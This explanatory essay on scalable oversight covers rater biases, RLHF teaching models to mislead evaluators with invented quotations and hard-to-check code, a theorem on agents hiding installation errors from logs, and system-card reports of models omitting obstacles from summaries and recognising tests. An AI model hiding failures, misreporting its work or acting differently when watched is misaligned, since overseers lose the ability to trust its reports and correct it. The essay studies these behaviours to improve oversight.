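# Overseeing a Stronger AI When Plausible and Correct Answers Look Alike

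## Why can a convincing answer pass for a correct one?

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research on supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. People already ask AI models questions they could not answer themselves, and developers train those models partly on people's judgments of the answers. Both practices depend on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. Researchers study what happens when people can't, and which procedures might restore that ability.

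A reading-comprehension question from Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, shows the difficulty on a small scale. A reader who has never seen a science-fiction story must decide what part a character called Teena plays in its first two chapters. One model argues that she goes hiking with her friend Eddie in the hills behind the college, where he teaches her all about isotopes. It supports this answer with a long quotation in which Eddie explains how scientists make ordinary elements radioactive inside a uranium pile. Eddie does give that explanation, but over dinner, well after the hike. On the hike itself, they looked for uranium and found none. A second model argues for the right answer and points to the dinner scene. The researchers remark that with a single adviser, it would be easy to present convincing quotations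 for either side.

The question comes from *QuALITY*, a dataset that many later oversight experiments use. To build it, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired 22 writers to read whole stories and articles and write multiple-choice questions that draw on several parts of the text. The texts average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Three or five people then read each text in full and answered without a time limit, while five others had 45 seconds per question, enough to skim or search for a keyword. The hard subset contains the 3,360 questions, out of 6,737, that most of the hurried readers got wrong. When three new readers had the whole text and no time limit, their majority vote matched the answer key on 93.5% of all questions and 89.1% of the hard ones. Surface cues help little, since picking the option whose words overlap most with the text gives the right answer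 26.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick among four.

This makes QuALITY convenient for studying oversight, because experimenters can keep the answer key while hiding the story from the judges. Khan and colleagues let the arguing models read the story but withheld it from the people and models judging them. The judges chose between the right answer and the best wrong one. A software tool checked each quotation against the story. It could confirm that Eddie's words were in the text, but not that he spoke them on the hike.

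### Approval as a training signal

The reader in this example is an overseer, a person or weaker model whose verdict is used to train a stronger model or to accept its work. The ground truth is the correct answer, which the experimenters know and the overseer does not. An overseer who accepts the isotope lesson on the hike has approved a wrong answer, which is called a false positive. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the overseer approves, and it can be very high even when overall accuracy is good. If a model is right 80% of the time, an overseer who approves everything is also right 80% of the time but has a false positive rate of 100%.

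Approval has consequences beyond the single answer because of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for turning a language model into an assistant. People rate or compare a model's answers. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments, and then adjust the first model so that its answers earn high predicted scores. The usual formula for comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

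1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))),

where r is the score that the reward model assigns. Truth enters this formula only through the raters. If they tend to prefer a wrong answer because it reads better, the best-fitting scores rank it higher, and the model in training then has a reason to produce more like it. Reward models often do put more weight on an answer's length, or on its agreement with the user, than they should, and less on factual correctness, according to *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*.

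Overseers make mistakes for different reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another. Teena's reader lacks information. Almost anyone who had the story would get the question right, so accurate quotations help a lot. Other overseers have the information they need but lack the skill to use it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) gave lay participants exam questions ranging from high-school to professional level, together with a model's answer and explanation. Participants went along with the model in 82% of their responses. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on those same questions. More explanation of the same kind would probably not have helped them much.

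The third cause is lack of time. The hard half of QuALITY demonstrates this, because the readers with 45 seconds had the text and could read well. Paid raters often work under milder time pressure. Experiments that hide a story from the overseer mostly reproduce the lack of information, and Khan and colleagues acknowledge that better access to information is only one way a future model may be stronger than its supervisor. Success on QuALITY is therefore weaker evidence about cases such as a mathematical proof that the overseer can read in full but not follow.

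### Fluency, confirmation and automation bias

An overseer who cannot check an answer directly often judges it by how it reads. Fluency bias is the tendency to believe something more because it is well expressed, confident or easy to follow, and psychologists have produced it just by changing the colour of type. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which are easy to read against white, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. The students judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance and the harder ones true at chance level, although the colour had no bearing on whether a statement was true. The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations.

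People may treat fluency as a sign of truth because it usually is one. In the experiments of *Reversing the Truth Effect*, a learning phase that reversed the usual link between fluency and truth also reversed the bias. People seem to have learned the link from experience. Relying on it is sensible with human writers, if those who know a subject tend to write about it more clearly, but not with language models, which write fluently even when they are wrong. The reversal also suggests that overseers could unlearn the habit, but they would need to find out which fluent answers were false, which they can't do without the ground truth.

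Two other biases can produce the same mistaken approval. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes, and an overseer can form that belief from the answer they have just read. Automation bias is trust in a machine because it is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on scalable oversight, adds to this definition that people then pay too little attention to contradictory information. In principle, one can separate the effects of the three biases by changing one thing at a time. Rewriting the same claim in clumsy prose should weaken fluency bias, attributing the claim to a junior colleague should weaken automation bias, and asking overseers to form their own view before they see it should weaken confirmation bias.

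Real studies seldom separate causes this cleanly. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT. The design was split evenly between error-free suggestions and suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant mistakes. About 70% of the physicians consulted the model, and those who got the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial's title calls this automation bias, while NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* calls it a "fluency trap". Either explanation could be right, since the bad advice came from a machine and also sounded plausible.

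In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered 16 dermatology questions each, first alone and then with an answer and citations from an AI system, CORA. The physicians judged whether each cited source supported CORA's answer and could then revise their own. Their average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 decisions, the physician had started out right and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that no citation supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where they judged that at least one did.

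The physicians responded to apparent evidence, much as Teena's reader might respond to a real quotation from the wrong scene. If they had simply deferred to the machine, they would have given way nearly every time, with or without a citation, as Chanda and colleagues point out. But the numbers are small, and the physicians rated the citations themselves. Confirmation bias may have led physicians already persuaded by the answer to read its sources more generously.

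### Length and assertiveness

Assertive wording affects raters much more than coloured type affects students. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make language models answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowdworkers marked errors in the answers and were told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then carefully checked 300 of the examples themselves. The table excludes refusals.

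| Tone of the answers | Factual errors marked by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Default | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the answers became more assertive, they contained more errors, but the crowdworkers reported fewer. In the assertive condition, the researchers found errors at about eleven times the rate the crowdworkers did. Part of the rise in real errors occurred because the cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be false. The researchers were also not neutral checkers, since they knew their own hypothesis, but marking error is unlikely to explain a gap this large. In a separate analysis by Hosking and colleagues, which bears directly on RLHF, factual errors lowered raters' overall quality scores much less than refusals did.

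Length has a similar effect on confidence. In a second set of experiments, with 179 participants, Steyvers and colleagues varied how sure an explanation sounded and how long it was. Longer explanations made people more confident that the model was right, but no better at telling when it was. The researchers measured this ability as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guesswork. It was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so they contained useful information about which answers might be wrong that the explanations did not convey. People got better at telling correct answers from wrong ones when the wording matched the model's internal confidence.

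Short answers are not necessarily safer. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge 15 explanations by GPT-5 of critical-thinking problems. Seven of the explanations had a wrong conclusion planted after sound reasoning. The estimated false positive rate, the share of wrong explanations judged correct, was 75% for short explanations, 46% for medium ones and 69% for long ones. A very short explanation may give the reader nothing to check, and a long one may give too much. But only seven wrong explanations were spread over the three lengths, so quirks of two or three problems could account for much of the pattern, and the margins of error overlap. The safer finding is that these professionals accepted a large share of the wrong explanations at every length, even though none was longer than 150 words.

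Overseers also can't rely on feeling doubtful when they are wrong. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people using retrieved evidence or a model's explanations had an average confidence above 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the judgments they got wrong.

### How persuasive models have become

Most of those studies used models that did not specifically try to persuade. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured what happens when models do try. Across four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations with an AI model, a human persuader or, as a control, a chatbot that discussed a neutral topic. In the first three experiments, participants rated their support for a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with a median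 length of 14 minutes. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion 8.3 points further than the control conversation did, and AI moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters. AI's lead was 5.9 points over professional canvassers and 8.2 points over ordinary members of the public. Coaching the debaters with the model that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

Slowing the AI down did close the gap. The unrestricted models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Held to the debaters' pace and length, the models did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims they made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Automation bias is an unlikely explanation for the models' advantage, because participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a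 machine. The advantage seems to come more from volume, which is a problem for any overseer because most people can't check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, and even a reader with enough knowledge can run out of time.

In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Conversations with AI raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus, compared with 6.6 for conversations with canvassers. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on a new donation was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This fading offers little protection to an overseer who approves an answer on the spot.

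Still, changing someone's opinion is different from misleading them about a fact. A policy proposal has no correct answer to check against, and a person who gives more to charity has not made a mistake. Nobody asked the participants to look for errors or paid them for finding any. The psychologist Tom Stafford, quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026), sees the result as good news for human reasonableness because the AI persuades by producing facts. That would be more reassuring if people could tell which of the facts were true. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The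 experiments do not give a false positive rate for overseers, but they suggest that people will not filter out false claims on their own.

The talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the underlying task as telling good answers from bad without access to the ground truth. Researchers have proposed several ways to attempt this. Recursive reward modelling trains AI assistants on easier tasks so that they can help people evaluate harder ones, then repeats the process. In debate, two AI systems argue before a judge, usually for opposing answers, so that each has a reason to expose the other's errors. Weak-to-strong generalization trains a strong model on a weaker overseer's labels, in the hope that the model will be more accurate than the labels.

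## What does a model learn when its overseer can be fooled?

An overseer who makes mistakes can still train a good model, as long as giving correct answers remains the best way to get approval. An invented example shows when that condition fails. Suppose an overseer approves 90% of correct answers, 30% of plainly wrong ones and, because of fluency bias, 80% of wrong ones that come with a polished explanation. If a model gives 60 correct answers, 30 plainly wrong ones and 10 polished wrong ones, the overseer approves 54 + 9 + 8 = 71 of the 100.

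Developers then train the model to get more approval. It can do this on the 30 plainly wrong answers by making them sound better or by correcting them.

| The model's answers | Correct | Correct and approved | Wrong but approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 54 | 17 | 71 |
| After polishing the 30 plain errors | 60 | 54 | 32 | 86 |
| After correcting the 30 plain errors | 90 | 81 | 8 | 89 |

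Correcting a plain error raises an answer's chance of approval from 30% to 90%, while polishing the error raises it to 80%. A model that could do either equally well would therefore learn to correct errors, but the two are rarely equally easy. If a failed correction leaves the answer plainly wrong, the model has to succeed in more than five out of six attempts before correcting earns more approval than polishing.

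The model can also fix some errors and polish the rest. If it knows enough to fix 10 of the 30 errors, fixing them raises the total from 71 to 77, and polishing the other 20 raises it to 87. Most of the gain then comes from polish. Training on approval therefore favours polish mainly where the model lacks the knowledge or information to find the right answer.

Once a model has learned to polish its answers, it also gains less approval by making them correct. Correcting an unpolished wrong answer raises approval by 60 percentage points, compared with only 10 for a polished one. A convincing style may also be easier to learn than correctness, since one style works on many questions while each correct answer may need different knowledge.

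The example optimistically assumes that the overseer approves correct answers more often than polished errors. But the correct explanation of something hard can be difficult to follow. If the overseer approved only 70% of such explanations, the model would gain approval by replacing them with polished errors, and training would make it less accurate.

False positive rates need careful reading. In the same example, the overseer approves 17 of the 40 wrong answers before training, a rate of 42.5%. Polishing the 30 plain errors raises the rate to 80%. Correcting them instead also raises it to 80%, because only the 10 polished errors remain, but the overseer then approves 8 wrong answers rather than 17. A fair comparison between two models has to use questions that both get wrong.

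### When the overseer sees only part of the work

In every row of the table, approvals minus correct answers equals wrong answers approved minus correct answers rejected. Before training, 71 − 60 = 17 − 6, and after polishing, 86 − 60 = 32 − 6. So if training raises approval without raising accuracy, the overseer must be approving more wrong answers, rejecting fewer correct ones, or both.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general result of this kind. It considers an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in steps, such as running commands on a computer. The agent knows everything relevant about the state of the computer, but the overseer sees only part of it. The overseer is otherwise close to ideal. They know what they want, form a belief about what probably happened, and compare two pieces of work using the Bradley-Terry formula.

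Let s be the full sequence of events and G(s) its true value to the overseer. The overseer sees only an observation, O(s), and several different sequences can produce the same observation. B(s′ | O(s)) is the probability that the overseer gives to each sequence s′ after seeing it. The value that the overseer assigns to the work is then

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′),

where the sum runs over all the sequences that might have happened. Ordinary RLHF makes no allowance for the hidden part. Given unlimited comparisons, it learns G_obs, give or take a constant, and trains the agent to maximise it. The agent learns to produce work that the overseer believes is good.

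Lang and colleagues split the overseer's mistakes into two. The overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero. Averaged over everything an agent does, these give the same equation as in the table:

apparent performance − true performance = overestimation − underestimation.

If no agent has both the best true performance and the best apparent performance, the agent that looks best must perform worse than the agent that is truly best. The left side of the equation is therefore larger for the agent that looks best. The right side must be larger too, which means more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues call it "deceptive inflation" when an agent looks better than the reference agent, here the truly best one, and also makes the overseer overestimate it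 more. They call it "overjustification" when an agent gives up true performance to reduce underestimation. The theorem establishes that RLHF in this setting produces at least one of the two.

In their example of deceptive inflation, an agent has to install a graphics driver and CUDA, which lets programs run general calculations on Nvidia's graphics chips. The agent can skip CUDA, install it normally, or install it with a command that discards error messages. The overseer reads only the log. If the installation fails and its errors are discarded, the log contains nothing about CUDA, just as if the agent had never tried to install it.

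For illustration, suppose a working installation is worth 6 points, a skipped one 0, a failure with a visible error −5, and a hidden failure −6, because the user gets no warning. If half of all attempts succeed, a normal attempt is worth 0.5 points on average, and an attempt that hides any errors is worth 0. But an overseer who finds no mention of CUDA in the log can't tell a hidden failure from a skipped installation. If they consider the two equally likely, they value such a log at −3. Hiding errors then appears to be worth (6 − 3) / 2 = 1.5 points, three times as much as a normal attempt, so the overseer's feedback wrongly favors it.

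This overseer is fairly suspicious but still teaches the agent to hide its failures. With these values, the overseer would have to be more than five-sixths sure that a silent log meant a hidden failure before the normal installation looked better. In Lang and colleagues' simulations of the same task, the agent switched from hiding errors to normal installation exactly where their theory predicted.

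A more suspicious overseer can cause the opposite problem. In a second task, the agent installs NumPy, a library for numerical work. A successful installation normally produces no message, but the agent can choose to produce a long, detailed log, which the overseer would prefer not to read. An overseer who suspects that no message means the agent skipped the installation will reward the long log, so the agent learns to produce it every time. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that they did last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next.

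One possible remedy is to give the training algorithm information about what the overseer could see and would have believed. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had failed to find the best behaviour. The adjusted method found it in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, an installation task, the agent kept hiding errors. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent used the command that discards errors, so feedback can't reveal how much the overseer would mind the command itself. The remedy also requires an accurate account of what a person believes after every possible observation, which nobody has for real raters.

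The theorem gives the direction of the problem but not its size, because it describes the best possible agent after unlimited feedback, and real training stops well short of that. It also covers overseers who lack information, not those who lack time or skill. An overseer with five minutes to read a ten-thousand-line log may be in much the same position as one who never received it, but measuring how people behave in that position takes an experiment.

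### Human evaluators before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to check the work of language models before and after RLHF. In the first task, which used QuALITY, a model chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one and wrote an argument for its choice. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 automatic tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests.

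The 35 people who judged the QuALITY answers were native English speakers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. Unlike the judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment, they could look at the story, but they had only three minutes per answer, far too little time to read it in full. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and the researchers had already dropped candidates who were careless or who agreed blindly with the model during practice.

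Human verdicts are too slow and expensive to use directly in training, so Wen and colleagues used three automatic substitutes. For QuALITY, they trained one reward model on verdicts that people had given on answers and arguments in Khan and colleagues' research. They trained another on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers on any subject. For programming, they observed that their evaluators wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for their problem. This reward agreed with the evaluators about as well as the evaluators agreed with one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

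RLHF raised approval in all three cases and barely raised correctness. The evaluators also got worse at their job.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' accuracy, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 | 57.1%, 41.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general chat preferences | 9.4 | 59.2%, 51.8% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
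| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 68.7%, 54.3% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The increases therefore can't come from the model fixing its easy mistakes and leaving the convincing ones, as happened in the invented example.

In the first QuALITY case, the evaluators ended up less accurate than a coin toss, probably because they approved fewer correct answers as well as more wrong ones. If about half the answers were wrong, a 24-point rise in approval of wrong answers would have raised overall approval by about 12 points, but it rose by only 6. Whether the evaluators found an answer convincing seems to have no longer depended on whether it was correct. This estimate is rough because the false positive rate comes from a selected set of questions.

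Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, made more errors after the model was trained, so the averages do not just reflect a few gullible people. The evaluators did not put in less effort either. The QuALITY evaluators used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds instead of 540) and ran slightly more tests.

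The evaluators' comments help explain what changed. Before RLHF, the model often defended wrong answers badly, sometimes starting with one option and ending with the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, and the material it made up was more relevant. When asked how open-access journals are funded, it supported a wrong answer with a made-up quotation full of economic statistics, and an evaluator gave those statistics as a reason for agreeing. It also made more use of real passages that seemed to support the wrong answer, much as in the example of Teena's hike.

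RLHF changed programs in a similar way. Wrong programs written after RLHF had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators found them harder to read and relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. On one problem, the trained model's program passed every test an evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the official tests. The program from before training passed 58.3%, but its clearer layout made its mistake easy to find, so an evaluator choosing between the two would have had good reason to prefer the trained model's program.

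Wen and colleagues also trained models with a perfect reward, given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every official test. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate increased much less than with the flawed rewards. On QuALITY, the model's explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure. This is evidence that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the errors convincing.

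A method for detecting deception from a model's internal activity did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' models. Other researchers had used it, with almost perfect results, to identify flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. A model that has learned to write persuasively may have no internal sign of its errors, although the experiment did not test that explanation.

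### The dispute over the training

In 2025, researchers who had worked together at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley published a critique of this experiment. They had planned to build on it and began by rerunning the code. They accepted that training on human approval can reward misleading people, but they disputed the claim that Wen and colleagues had observed this under standard RLHF, because they thought the QuALITY set-up had left the model with little to learn except how to mislead.

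The first problem they identified was that neither reward model for QuALITY was given the story. Each scored an argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself. For the reward model trained on similar arguments, this is consistent with Wen and colleagues' description of their training data, which lists those inputs and no story. Such a reward model can favour arguments that resemble good ones, but it cannot check a claim or quotation against the text.

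The second problem was that the model in training rarely received enough of the story either, because the code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. The critics had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to choose the right answer. This is another model's estimate, but GPT-4o was reasonably good at understanding these stories, choosing the right answer more than 90% of the time when given the full text.

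These conditions match the part of the invented example where polish raises reward the most. The model usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognise it. A model that is guessing can improve only its arguments. In the critics' rerun, the model ended up giving the same letter for about 98% of questions. Its reward rose during training while its accuracy fell slightly.

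The critics then fixed the set-up that used the reward model trained on general chat preferences. They gave the full story to both the reward model and the model being trained. They also replaced Llama 2, which Wen and colleagues had trained, with the newer Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts. They asked this model to reason before answering and gave the reward model more careful instructions. Reward and accuracy now rose together, and accuracy reached about 70%, so the model was learning through RLHF to answer the questions.

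Because the critics had changed several things at once, they also ran a version with the newer model and new instructions but with the stories cut or missing as before. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement to 70%. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing stories can't fully explain the original pattern. Some of it must depend on the older model or instructions. The critics see this as a sign that the original result is fragile. The lack of a decline doesn't show that the arguments had stopped becoming more misleading, because a model can make its errors more convincing without becoming less accurate.

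Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately designed the reward models to be flawed, to imitate flawed supervision. They withheld the story to represent a rater who has too little time to check a long article for every answer. They pointed out that earlier oversight experiments had also hidden the story from judges, and that many developers cut long texts to save computing power. They argued that the misleading behaviour could fairly be called unintended, because they had never instructed the model to deceive anyone or rewarded it for deception as such.

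The two sides mostly agree about what the code did but disagree about what it represents. The comparison with hurried raters holds only partly, because someone with three minutes can still search the story for a quotation and notice that it isn't there, and Khan and colleagues' judges had the quotation checker. A reward model with neither the checker nor the story can't penalise an invented quotation for being missing from it. Wen and colleagues' reward probably missed more errors than most human raters do, so their experiment probably overstates how much ordinary RLHF would teach a model to make things up.

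The critique does not refute the human results. People with the story in front of them accepted wrong answers much more often after the model was trained, and the critics did not repeat that part of the study. Their rerun covered only one of the three cases. They did not retrain a model with the other QuALITY reward, where the evaluators' accuracy fell furthest, and they made only small checks of the programming task. In those checks, they found that the study's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which might have encouraged dense code. But they doubted that this explained most of the effect on the programming evaluators.

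The programming result is therefore the better evidence about RLHF in general. Its reward had a realistic weakness, since it relied on a few easy tests much as the evaluators did, and the model usually had the whole problem to work from. But the result comes from only one small model and ten evaluators. The QuALITY results apply more narrowly, to what a model learns when it can't find the right answer and its reward can't detect a wrong one. They don't show how often that happens in the training of current models, which probably depends on how difficult the task is and how carefully developers design the reward.

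### Unreported obstacles in current models

Partial observation also arises in everyday use of agents. A person who gives an agent a day's work often reads only its final summary, which is like the log in Lang and colleagues' example. If the agent could not find a file and left this out of the summary, unfinished work may look finished.

OpenAI now measures how often its models fail to mention obstacles to their work. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which reports safety tests of the new models, calls this "Blocker Deception". The card covers GPT-6.2 Astra and the more economical GPT-6.2 Sol, both released in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, in two tests both models failed more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles such as a missing file. On most other alignment tests they scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra, and they took fewer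 improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the system card's summary point by point. The summary describes both models as "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work", meaning obstacles they had come across. Mowshowitz doubts that similar scores mean similar safety, because he expects the tests to become more misleading over time and the tasks to become harder. The card gives some support for his concern about misleading tests, since it reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. If a model reports its problems more fully when it recognises a test, the test will underestimate how often it omits them in ordinary use.

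OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, includes "Coding Deception" and "Broken Search Tool" among its tests for deceptive interactions with users. Later that month, Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, relayed a New York Times report that OpenAI had scrapped that model's release because it fell short of safety standards. This suggests that developers regard deceptive behaviour as a practical problem, but it is weak evidence about overstated work in particular, since deception can take many other forms.

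None of this shows why GPT-6.2 leaves obstacles out. Training on approval is one plausible cause. If raters or automatic graders prefer a clean report and can't see what went wrong, the agent gets more reward by omitting the problem, as the installation example predicts. A preference for brevity could have the same result without fooling anyone during training. OpenAI says both models do better work with fewer output tokens, and a model that learns to write less may drop obstacles along with other details.

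OpenAI also found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. The models can often report an obstacle when told to, so a simple lack of ability is unlikely to explain the omissions. But the finding does not help to choose between approval training and a habit of brevity, because both would leave that ability intact.

A controlled experiment could test whether a model learns to leave obstacles out of its reports because its raters can't see them. Developers could train two copies of the same model with the same limit on report length. Raters of the first copy would read only the final report, while raters of the second would also receive a reliable list of everything that had gone wrong. If only the first copy learned to leave out obstacles, the raters' limited view would be the likely cause. If both did, brevity or some other part of the training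 would be a more likely cause.

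## Does talking to a model help non-experts catch its mistakes?

The overseers in Wen and colleagues' experiment judged finished answers and couldn't question the model that wrote them. In everyday use, someone who doubts an answer can ask what a term means, or rephrase the question and see whether the reply changes. If this reliably exposed mistakes, people could supervise a model that knows more than they do without any special procedure. To test whether it does, researchers need questions that the overseer can't answer alone but someone else can.

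### Sandwiching

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) described how to set up such a test, starting from the example of health advice. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, had been trained on so much medical text that it could probably have given better advice than strangers on Reddit, but it tended to imitate them instead. Cotra asked how people who know less medicine than the model could get its best advice and recognize when they had it.

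Her proposal, sandwiching, places the model between non-experts who know less about a task than it does and experts who know more. One of her examples is translation between English and French. Researchers first train a model with the help of people fluent in both languages, which shows how good it can get. Then people fluent in only one of the languages, perhaps with a dictionary, try to bring the model to the same standard without using anything from the bilingual group. They can have it explain its choices in simpler terms, split the work into small pieces, or train other models to help them judge.

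*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) divides this work into two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts work with the model until they are convinced that it does the task well. The experts judge whether the non-experts succeeded only after this inner loop ends. In the outer loop, researchers revise the method and run the inner loop again. They want a method that works on the first attempt, when nobody is there to catch the mistakes.

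The experts must be able to check the task, because otherwise nobody could tell which approved answers were wrong or calculate a false positive rate. They must also stay out of the inner loop, or the experiment would partly measure their help, which won't be available once a model knows more than any expert. Cotra expects that a method that works in several subjects, and for people at several skill levels, would probably keep working when models become slightly better than the best experts. It is harder to be confident about a model far ahead of them, since its mistakes may also be more convincing.

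One reader of Cotra's post objected that people have faced this problem for centuries without solving it. A business owner who needs a contract knows what it should achieve but not the law, while the lawyer knows the law but not what the owner wants. The reader expected an owner with legal expertise to get a much better contract than the two of them could produce together. That may be right about contracts, but a non-expert can ask a model two hundred questions for very little money, then ask them all again in a new session where the model has no memory of its first answers. A business owner can't do either with a lawyer.

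### What an oversight method has to beat

The easiest baseline to beat is an overseer who answers without the model's help. Almost any contact with a more accurate model will improve on that, including blind trust. A method should therefore also beat simple deference, in which the overseer accepts every answer and so matches the model's accuracy. If people using a method are less accurate than the model, they would have got more answers right by deferring.

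Researchers also compare methods with consultancy, in which a person gets advice from a single adviser. In assigned consultancy, the experimenter chooses which answer the adviser argues for, and that answer is wrong half the time. This produces as much data on wrong answers as on right ones, and people who simply trust the adviser score only 50%. But real assistants usually argue for the answer they would give anyway, which is often right much more than half the time. In open consultancy, the adviser also argues for its own answer, so people who simply trust it are right as often as it is.

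The choice of baseline can decide whether a method looks successful. Suppose people using a new method get 70% of answers right, 20 points better than if they trusted an assigned adviser. If the same model is right 75% of the time when it picks its own answers, people would do better to drop the method and trust the model. Assigned consultancy is a good test of whether people can resist a misleading adviser, but it can't show whether a method would improve on trusting the assistant they already have.

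The term "open consultancy" has two meanings, according to a footnote in *Confirmation bias*. Fabien Roger, who introduced the term in 2024, meant an adviser that developers have trained to get the evaluator to agree with the answers it picks. Other researchers, including those who ran the experiments below, use a model without that training. They accept that Roger's version would be harder to beat.

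### The first sandwiching experiment

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, gave non-experts a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant trained with RLHF to be helpful. The first task was MMLU, a set of four-option questions taken largely from practice tests for high-school, university and professional exams. The second was QuALITY. Participants had the whole story but only five minutes, and reading it properly would have taken 15 to 30. The researchers used existing answer keys in place of the experts.

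Five people worked on each task, MMLU and QuALITY. They answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it. They could ask the model anything and clear the conversation to start again. After each question, they saw the right answer. The researchers then excluded one person from each group for performing too well. On MMLU, the excluded person scored 84% unaided, compared with 57% for the others. On QuALITY, the figures were 89% and 49%.

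| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (MMLU, estimated) or readers without a time limit (QuALITY) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

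For the third row, the model reasoned through each question 20 times, and a reward model picked the best attempt. People with the model scored about 10 points higher than this, so they did better than the unaided overseer and better than they would have by simply deferring to the model.

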